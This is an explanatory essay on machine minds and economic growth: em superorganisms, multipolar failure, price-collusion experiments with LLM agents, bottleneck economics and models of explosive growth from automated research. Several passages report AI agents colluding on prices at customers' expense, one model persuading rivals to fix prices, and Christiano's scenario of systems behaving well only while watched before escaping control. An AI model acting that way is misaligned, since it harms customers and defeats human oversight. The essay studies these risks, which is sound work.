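The first group becomes enormously rich but loses nearly all its influence. Music and friendship could therefore survive among owners even if wages were too low to support them. But this requires the rival group to respect the first group's property even when the rival group owns 99.7% of everything, and Bostrom questions whether the minority could hold out indefinitely. Sharing wealth with newly made copies would not help either without a limit on copying, because the fastest copiers would use up whatever the others gave.

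### Systems that each do their job

Competition could also go wrong without any change in what minds value. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano argues that machine learning makes us much better at achieving what we can measure, but not as good at achieving what we want. A city that rewards its systems for reducing reported crime may get fewer reports instead of less crime. Firms can likewise raise profits by manipulating customers or regulators. People would notice and correct such problems for a while, but human judgment would matter less as the systems became harder to understand.

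Christiano also describes a more sudden danger. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well while people are watching because this helps them gain it. A war or natural disaster could then push a few systems into unfamiliar conditions, where they stopped behaving well. Their failures would disrupt other systems, until people could no longer regain control. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind also worry about failures spreading. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they expect an economy of AI agents to develop in close connection with the human one, so a crisis among the agents could spread to everyone else.

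The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more emphasis on relations between firms. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies that automate their management because automated companies make decisions and negotiate faster. These companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and energy, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from people. By the time everyone sees that it is using up resources humans need, such as farmland and drinking water, it is too well defended and too much a part of daily life to stop. Replacing any one company would change little, because another would take over its role.

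If each machine really served its owner, the owners could try to prevent this by asking their machines to negotiate a limit, and machines might be better at this than people are. Critch would answer that a firm that waits for an agreement loses business to firms that don't, so a machine can serve its owner well and still add to the harm. His story therefore depends on the parties failing to make binding agreements before competition removes those most willing to sign. It seems least plausible within a single well-governed country and most plausible between rival states.

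### Experiments with economies of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave in markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they soon charged more than competitive prices, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more. They seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid starting a price war. Newer models have done similar things. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run simulated vending machines, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices.

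These results count against the idea that machines in a market must compete until no profit is left. They also show that cooperation among the agents may do little good for anyone else, since customers bore the cost.

Agents can be poor at competition in other ways too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues let some agents shop for customers while others sold for businesses. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when they could search perfectly, but did worse when they had more options to consider. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. This is a small example of Christiano's worry, because businesses in such a market would gain more by investing in speed than in what customers want.

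The most relevant experiment for the hopeful view is probably *Institutional AI* (2026), in which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could prevent collusion. Their agents ran firms, and each could raise prices by cutting its firm's output. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate system monitored the market and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. So law among machines can work, at least in a simple market whose enforcer the agents cannot attack or bribe. None of these agents could copy themselves or build up power over years, so the experiments cannot test Bostrom's claims about selection.

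### Groups of identical copies

If machines can collude with rivals, they may cooperate even more closely with copies of themselves. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considers groups of related ems whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He calls such a group a "superorganism", by analogy with an ant colony.

Copies' willingness to be ended would bring large economic benefits. A superorganism could save an em when it is most rested and focused, then make all its spurs, or single-task copies, from that state. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best graduate as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. A group that had developed a valuable skill could limit its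 own numbers to keep its wages high, without needing a court to stop anyone from copying its members.

The same method lets the group trust its copies. Before using a saved mind widely, the group can test the mind's loyalty in staged situations and examine its software. The group then runs each copy only briefly, ending it before its experiences can change its values.

The argument holds if even a few people would accept this life. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might see deletion as mere forgetting, as Hanson expects ems to. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a cause, knowing that copies would carry on their life's work.

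It also needs strong competition. When wages barely cover running costs, workers who refuse deletion fail for the same reason as the music lover. Bostrom adds that a superorganism's advantage would be greatest if the law banned involuntary deletion, because ordinary firms would then have to support obsolete workers forever, while a superorganism's workers would volunteer to be deleted.

Shulman extended the argument from emulations to intelligent software in general in an Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. AI companies already run many identical copies of one model, as in his scenario, but the shared loyalty he describes is not routine, because copies that receive instructions from different customers may work against one another.

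Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would cooperate more easily, but expects the effect to stay small. He argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that, in evolution and in human organisations, values are closely aligned within a body or a team but much less so within a species or a nation. Copies that adapt to different jobs also learn different things and may be hard to merge again, so a group that keeps returning to one template loses much of what its members discover. Property and contracts could provide most of the same benefits, and a superorganism would need them anyway to protect itself from other groups.

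Bostrom partly answers the problem of variety. A superorganism could train one copy as an accountant and another as an engineer, although both would still have the same underlying talents. He also notes that the members do not have to be copies, as long as they share a goal. This makes superorganisms easier to imagine, but it requires engineers to know how to give different minds the same goal.

### From many groups to one

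Even if superorganisms defeat every other kind of organisation, this does not produce a single ruler. Others tend to copy a successful method, so there would probably be many superorganisms. Shulman describes how they could become one through war or by treaty.

His war example has two powers that can destroy each other. Whichever strikes first wins but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. In a society of individuals, each member would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would see the same outcome as a temporary loss of copies, which it could replace using hardware captured from the enemy. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months even without the captured hardware.

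But backups also protect the defender. If a power can survive the loss of nine tenths of its members, its enemy cannot easily destroy it with one strike, and hidden copies could fight on from any remaining computers. The example works only if the attacker can find nearly all the defender's hardware before the defender responds. If hiding and repairing computers takes fewer resources than finding and destroying them, superorganisms could coexist for a long time.

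A treaty would avoid the fighting, but rivals would need a way to check that everyone kept to it. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams of copies from each side, run inside a program that all sides can examine. The teams would watch every territory for violations and could send only short, public messages. Regular resets to an earlier state would erase any secrets they learned, so a country could admit them without helping its enemies prepare an attack. Enough such teams could amount to a singleton that no one party controls.

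Each side would have to trust both the program and the chips it ran on, since a hidden flaw in either could turn the inspectors into spies. The motive is more plausible than the technology. Superorganisms in close competition would be under pressure to make risky changes to their own minds, and those that valued their current nature would have good reason to want a limit on such changes. Shulman acknowledges that by then competition might already have left them with values we would consider inhuman.

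### A second transition

One power might also gain control through a further technological breakthrough, which Bostrom calls a "second transition". For example, if ems came first, they might later develop designed AI that could improve itself. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another set of notes from the reading group, this possibility makes it unclear whether developing emulations first would reduce the total risk.

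Bostrom starts with two projects that reach superintelligence a few days apart, too close together for either to dominate. Machines then do research thousands of times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, a three-day lead equals about eight years of human research. If the next breakthrough takes only hours, the leader could complete it and act before its rival caught up. Unlike American leaders in 1945, its decision makers would also have superintelligent advice about how to use the opportunity.

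The lead matters only if the rival cannot copy the breakthrough equally fast. A secret that takes two years to leak today would leak in less than a day if spying also became 1,000 times faster. Bostrom accepts that this would cancel the effect. He says a takeover depends on how fast the second transition is compared with everything else happening at the time, so general acceleration makes it no easier. A breakthrough in software seems the most likely to be fast enough, although it is also the easiest to steal. New weapons or factories would be harder to copy, but rivals could prepare while the leader built them.

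## The view that bottlenecks keep growth ordinary

Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree about who would own or control machine minds, but all think such minds could transform the world within a few years. Many economists, by contrast, accept that AI will improve quickly but still expect growth to stay close to its usual rate for decades.

People who hold this view start from the fact that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that growth never sped up over that time, even as Americans adopted electric power, engines, semiconductors and the internet. He suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could be the next of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that the computer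 on an office desk is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

### Why spending moves to the slowest task

Suppose a tailor spends half an hour cutting the cloth for a shirt and half an hour sewing it, so he makes eight shirts in an eight-hour day. Then he gets a machine that cuts cloth instantly and costs nothing to run. He can now sew all day and make 16 shirts, but a better cutting machine can't raise his output any further. His customers used to pay half the price of a shirt for cutting and half for sewing, but now they pay only for sewing. If he gets 1% faster at sewing each year, his output grows by 1% a year.

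The economist William Baumol described the same pattern across whole economies in 1967 and called it the "cost disease". Aghion and colleagues give the example of farming, whose productivity rose quickly while its share of national income fell. Computers have also become vastly cheaper, but by Jones's figures, information technology has made up only about 3% to 4.5% of American output since 1985.

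In the model that Aghion and colleagues built on this idea, machines' share of income rises when they take over more tasks and falls when they become more plentiful, because whatever they make gets cheaper. For example, machines earn a third of all income if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, they do half of all tasks, and there are two units of capital for each worker. If capital per worker then doubles, their share falls to 20%, and they would have to do 59% of tasks to bring it back to a third.

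The two forces can stay in balance indefinitely. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, income per person in this example eventually grows at a steady 2%. In one of the simulations by Aghion and colleagues, workers keep earning about two thirds of all income even as their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. This could explain why growth rates and income shares stayed so stable through two centuries of automation.

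### Jones and Tonetti's measurements

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure how much automation has contributed to growth so far. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine as soon as it is cheaper. The switch saves almost nothing at first, because the two cost the same at that moment, but the gain comes afterwards as machines improve much faster than people.

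Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in every decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and they improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had bought the same better machines after 1950 but used them only for tasks that machines already did, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

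These numbers are rough and have already changed between drafts. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reproduces an earlier abstract with a gap of at least five points between machines and people. In February 2026, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed about half of past growth to automation. The results also depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

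Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while the rest stayed as they were. If those tasks now take a share s of all spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output rises to this multiple of its present level:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti work out examples for the first two rows below, and the third uses the same formula.

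| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.007 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid work (a third of spending) | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything (95% of spending) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1% larger, and replacing half of all paid work, roughly the part people do at a computer, would add 19%.

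The 19% gain is based on the replaced workers staying idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model would give a gain of about 48%. The tailor's output doubled only because he used the time he saved to sew more. Even so, a 48% gain spread over 20 years adds about two percentage points to annual growth, which is far from explosive.

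To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model, so that automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be without any acceleration. In a second scenario, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040 (13% in Jones's slides from May 2026), and income becomes infinite just before 2060 unless there are essential tasks that only people can do. But this scenario begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate.

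If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes even in the slow scenario. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5%, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. Yet the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from growth statistics which one we were on.

The slow forecast is also close to a tipping point. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and by their approximation, growth becomes explosive in the long run if that rate exceeds about 1.75%. Even below that threshold, growth in their central case approaches 19% a year in the very distant future. Their model therefore supports Hanson's view that machine labour could greatly speed up growth. They differ from him mainly in expecting it to take many decades.

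### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus searched economic statistics for early signs of such an acceleration. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his examples, in which capital becomes 10% more productive every year and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital (such as computers and software) is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the pace of innovation stays constant. Nordhaus derived six tests from this kind of model and applied them to American data up to about 2014, with the following results.

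| What the test asks | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one? | Unclear |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No |
| Is a growing share of income going to capital? | Yes |
| Is capital growing faster and faster compared with output? | No |
| Do computers and software make up a growing share of all capital? | Yes |
| Is productivity growth rising in industries that use information technology, which would suggest that the statistics miss improvements in it? | No |

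The two trends that passed were so slow that, if they continued, growth would not reach 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, for a century or more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* builds on his six indicators and sets rules in advance for how strongly each reading counts. The Lab cautions that even readings consistent with a takeoff would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

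These tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way in the early 2010s, but much weaker evidence about machines with abilities no computer had then. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below a half on economic arguments alone, and added that even a singularity a century away would be one of the most important facts about the future.

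### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made a forecast for a much shorter period. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which lets economists estimate the gain to the whole economy by multiplying the share of tasks a technology affects by the average cost saving on those tasks (Acemoglu 2025, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*).

In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI-driven productivity gains* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by only 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year. About 20% of tasks seemed open to AI, and he assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He combined that figure with an average productivity gain of about 14% from existing studies.

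*Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that many other academic economists expect far larger gains than Acemoglu does. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, over ten times as much. The result therefore depends heavily on the inputs, and Acemoglu's came from the first generation of tools. If AI affected three times as many tasks and saved three times as much on each, his method would give about 6% over ten years, which is nine times his estimate but still only about 0.6 percentage points a year. His method works well for modest savings on existing tasks, but it was not built for machines that take over whole occupations or do their own research.

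### Slow diffusion

Even a very useful technology can take decades to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. The later steps depend on training, law and trust, which change slowly however fast the inventors work. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saw large gains only decades later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Jones makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

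This argument is about how quickly AI changes the economy, and the changes could still be large in the end. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. The comparison with electricity is also limited, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas a new AI model reaches its users through computers they already own. New firms could also organise their work around AI from the start and take business from older ones, although they would still need licences, customers and premises.

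### Where faster work becomes output

Software is the best place to look for these bottlenecks, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

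| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers with AI wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the changes and prepare each release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in general. There was also a bottleneck after release. New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces in Demirer and colleagues' study, but people did not use new apps any more than before. The extra apps may have been poor, or customers may need time to find them.

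Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents that work alongside a developer raised them by 20%, which accounts for the whole 30% increase. So the agents that work alone produced more code and more commits but hardly any more finished software. This may change if later agents can review code as well as write it. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving money without adding to public releases.

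An earlier and broader study found the same gap. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimated that AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' output by only 3.6%.

National statistics are harder to interpret. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, puts American productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. Output grew faster than employment, but a gap of at least two percentage points has appeared in nearly a third of years since 1950. The article also cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributes about nine tenths of American growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in data centres and the like. If he is right, AI was adding to growth much more through companies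 building it than through other firms using it.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He thinks productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that firms are reaching the "harvest phase" of a J-curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). On this theory, firms first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, which lowers their measured productivity, and benefit later. Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, who credits AI because output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter while employment there fell. Productivity growth varies too much from year to year to tell from 2025 alone who is right.

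Even if investors are right to bet on more than ordinary gains in the AI industry, growth in the whole economy could remain ordinary. According to Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and would spend about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that such spending implies a possible boom in which productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. If the sector makes up 5% of the economy and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, that boom would increase total output by only about 2%.

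### Whether the bottlenecks would last

All these calculations assume that people go on doing the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for several decades people may keep tasks such as looking after a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. Once people are no longer the weak links, growth doesn't depend on how well machine work substitutes for theirs.

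Jones and Tonetti would accept the logic, since growth in their own model can explode once machines do everything. The dispute is about timing, especially for robots. Bayesian Investor argues that AI's rapid progress on computer tasks will carry over to physical ones, and that robots now mainly need more training data, more computing power and ordinary engineering. That could be right, but the evidence for rapid progress comes mostly from tasks on a screen, and a robot electrician has to work in old buildings where the walls vary. Emulations would remove the bottleneck in mental work much more completely, because a copied brain could do any mental work that its original could. Hanson's critics would then have to rely on physical and political limits, as Caplan mostly does.

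Growth may also speed up before machines can do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential to all output, but making robots, solar panels and mining equipment does not require kindergarten teachers. If machines could do all the work in a group of industries that supply one another, those industries could grow very fast while schools and hospitals stayed the same. This is a serious gap in the weak-link argument. Such growth would matter less for national income as usually measured, because the industries' products would become cheap and make up a smaller share of it, as food and computers have. But it could matter a great deal for military power or a country's ability to build.

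The growth rate of such industries depends on how quickly robots and factories could make more robots and factories. Hanson's figure is one to three months for machine shops that buy their metal, chips and power from others. Forethought's figure is about a year for robot factories built with today's technology.

The figures in Jones and Tonetti's model point to slower growth for the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti value all capital at 2.5 years of output, so each dollar of capital corresponds to 40 cents of output a year, and they assume that 5% of capital wears out annually. Suppose robots do all the work and a dollar of capital, including robots, still yields 40 cents.

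| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (their assumption) | 3% | 23 years |
| 50% | 15% | 5 years |
| 100% | 35% | 2.3 years |

At today's rate of investment, even an economy without human workers would grow by only 3% a year until its machines improved. For the economy to double in one year with everything reinvested, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.05, more than two and a half times as much as now. That may be possible, because much of today's capital is houses and roads, which produce little, while robots could run a factory day and night. Forethought's figure is therefore more plausible for a fast-growing industrial sector than for a whole economy, whose owners would also spend some of its output on things like homes and holidays.

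Some limits would remain even with perfect robots. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links after 2030, mostly in things like energy. With enough robots, people could build power stations and mines much faster, so these limits may allow growth well above 3% while ruling out an economy that doubles every few weeks.

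Another reply is that no earlier technology could replace labour in general. Steam engines and computers took over particular tasks, and people moved to others, including many new ones. Nordhaus illustrates the difference with aircraft. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but a drone needs no pilot, so output per pilot becomes infinite. A machine that could learn any job could also learn the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. If AI becomes such a machine, 150 years of growth at 2% is weak evidence about growth afterwards.

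The historical record is much better evidence about the period before then. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over more than two thirds of the tasks people did in 1950, yet growth did not accelerate. AI could therefore take over much more work, and do it very well, without much effect on national income. Research has bottlenecks too, since people still decide which questions are worth asking.

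This period could be dangerous even if growth is slow. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring its dangers sooner, because damaging a single link can break the chain. An AI system better than any person at software engineering might add little to national income, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

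## Would automated research make growth keep accelerating?

Weak links can hold growth down for as long as people do the slow tasks, but machines that do research could shorten that period by improving other machines. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on this feedback being strong. Economists who expect ordinary growth mostly think it will be weak or will take many decades to build up.

### Machines that produce and machines that invent

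Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production from automating research. If machines can do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, growth speeds up under almost any standard assumptions, even if land and minerals are scarce. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year and the population stays constant. Capital now earns about a third of income, and part of each year's extra output becomes new machines and buildings, so output grows by 1.5% a year. If machines did all the work and natural resources earned 5% of income, capital would earn the other 95%, and the same 1% improvement would make output grow by 20% a year.

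The effect of automating research alone is less certain. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology A is proportional to L^λ / A^β, where L is the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now let machines do the research while people still produce the goods. The stock of machines grows with output, and output grows with A × L, so A × L takes the place of L:

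growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(λ − β)

With a constant workforce, technology growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that λ/β is about one third across the economy. On that estimate, automated research could not sustain even steady growth without a growing population. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33% to 0.5%.

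A large boom could still come before that modest result. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months, and at that rate it would grow tenfold in under three years. Trammell and Korinek point out that such a boom might last long enough to produce machines that can automate production too, after which growth would no longer depend on research alone.

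Machine researchers may also have a higher λ/β than people. Human brains combine poorly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger mind that considers more ideas together. A laboratory could also copy its best researcher, while the average ability of human researchers seems to have fallen as more people have entered research. One study that corrects for this fall puts λ/β at about three fifths, which is still too low for an explosion. But the ratio varies widely between industries. It is about five for computer chips and seems to be above one for AI software.

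Other parts of economic theory suggest that an explosion is less likely. Some knowledge comes only from practical experience, so a million virtual researchers might run out of new information from the outside world. If better inventions replaced old ones ever faster, inventors would also have less time to profit from each one, and fewer firms would pay for research. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, automating part of research slows growth for this reason. This objection seems weaker for an AI company that uses its discoveries to improve its own systems, since it benefits from those discoveries even if it never sells them.

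In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI that could replace most human labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They considered nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it unwarranted. A central argument for explosive growth is that any number of workers can use the same idea, so doubling workers, machines and ideas together more than doubles output.

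### The condition for an explosion

Davidson and colleagues work out how strong this feedback has to be when several kinds of research help one another. In their model, people and machines produce goods, improve AI software, improve computer hardware and improve technology in general. The condition uses these symbols:

- fY, fS, fH and fA are the shares of tasks that machines do in goods production, software research, hardware research and general research.
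- bS, bH and bA measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in the three kinds of research. If b is 2, research effort must rise by 2% for every 1% of progress just to keep progress steady.
- a is capital's share of income, about one third.

A simplified version of the derivation follows the total amount of work that AI systems can do. Call its growth rate x, and write gS, gH, gA and gY for the growth rates of software, hardware, general technology and output. AI systems can do more work when software becomes more efficient, when chips improve, or when a richer economy buys more chips:

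x = gS + gH + gY

Suppose the number of human researchers stays constant. If machines do a share fS of software research, 1% more AI work adds fS per cent to the research effort. Dividing by bS gives the progress this effort can sustain, and the same reasoning applies to the other two kinds of research:

gS = (fS/bS) × x

gH = (fH/bH) × x

gA = (fA/bA) × x

Output grows through better technology, through more capital and through AI systems that do part of labour's work. Capital grows as fast as output, so

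gY = gA + a×gY + (1−a)×fY×x

and solving for gY gives

gY = gA/(1−a) + fY×x

Putting all of these into the first equation gives

x = [fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1−a)bA)] × x

The sum in brackets plays the same part as k in Yudkowsky's reactor. It is the percentage of further AI work that 1% more AI work makes possible, so the condition for explosive growth is

fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1−a)bA) > 1

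"Explosive" here means the growth rate keeps rising, whether or not it has reached 30% a year. Davidson and colleagues set bS at about 1, bH at 0.2 and bA at 3.1. The hardware value is low because chips have improved very quickly relative to the growth in research effort. If machines do the same share f of the tasks in each automated sector, the sum reaches one at the following points.

| What machines partly automate | Sum | Share of tasks needed |
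|---|---|---|
| Goods production and all research | 7.5 × f | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 × f | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 5 × f | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 × f | 100%, and then only on the edge |

These thresholds are surprisingly low, and they depend mainly on the figure for hardware. Trammell and Korinek warn that this figure is based on the assumption that chipmakers gained nothing from progress in other industries. If bH were 1 instead of 0.2, machines would have to do 29% of the tasks in every sector, and automating hardware research alone would only just reach the threshold for accelerating growth.

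The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks. If tasks are complements and machines do 20% of chip research, the people who do the other 80% will eventually limit progress, however much AI work is available. Growth could then keep accelerating only if machines kept taking over more tasks, so reaching 13% once would not be enough. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if machines take over tasks fast enough.

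Knowing that growth passes the threshold also isn't enough to predict its speed. Suppose only software research is fully automated, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If bS is 1, a thousandfold improvement takes 10 years. If bS is 0.9, growth is explosive and the same improvement takes 7.5 years. If bS is 1.1, growth slows down and it takes 14 years. These differences are important, but all three cases would transform the software industry, and they would be hard to tell apart for the first few years.

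In their simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that machines do all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The sum is then 1.32, and their model reaches a singularity within six years. Without the 5% of hardware research, the sum would be only 1.07. The forecast therefore depends on full automation of software research, which had not happened by October 2026, and most of its acceleration comes from faster progress in chips. The condition also leaves out the years it takes to build a chip factory.

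### Can more researchers make up for scarce computing power?

AI research requires both ideas and chips to run experiments. If chips are scarce, a laboratory with a million virtual researchers may be unable to test most of their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions under which software could still improve explosively with a fixed stock of chips.

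The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. If it is above one, thinking can replace experiments, and an explosion needs only λ to be larger than β, as before. If it is exactly one, λ must be larger than β after being multiplied by the weight of researchers in the research process. If it is below one, extra researchers eventually add almost nothing, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

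One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and employees is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years, and the companies used much more of it per employee, as expected if the two are good substitutes. A 1% rise in salaries relative to the price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing per employee, which suggests that thinking can largely replace computing.

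But a researcher who wants to improve the newest models may need experiments of nearly the same size. Such experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than the price of computing fell. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

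The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The staff counts include people in sales and operations, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so one of the two inputs never changes. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

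How much scarce computing power would limit automated research depends partly on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the full size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many experiments. A one-time gain like this would not change the condition for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, scarce computing power would limit them less and less.

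### How many researchers can work at once

A laboratory with plenty of chips could still run out of ways to divide up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers there are, they cannot do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test one round of improvements before starting the next. Standard growth models account for duplicated effort but ignore this limit, so they allow progress to become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

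Trammell thinks two things limit AI research in this way. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments but do not shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit their contributions together. Better tools can let more researchers work together usefully, and Trammell gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. But people or machines have to invent these tools, and that may get harder too.

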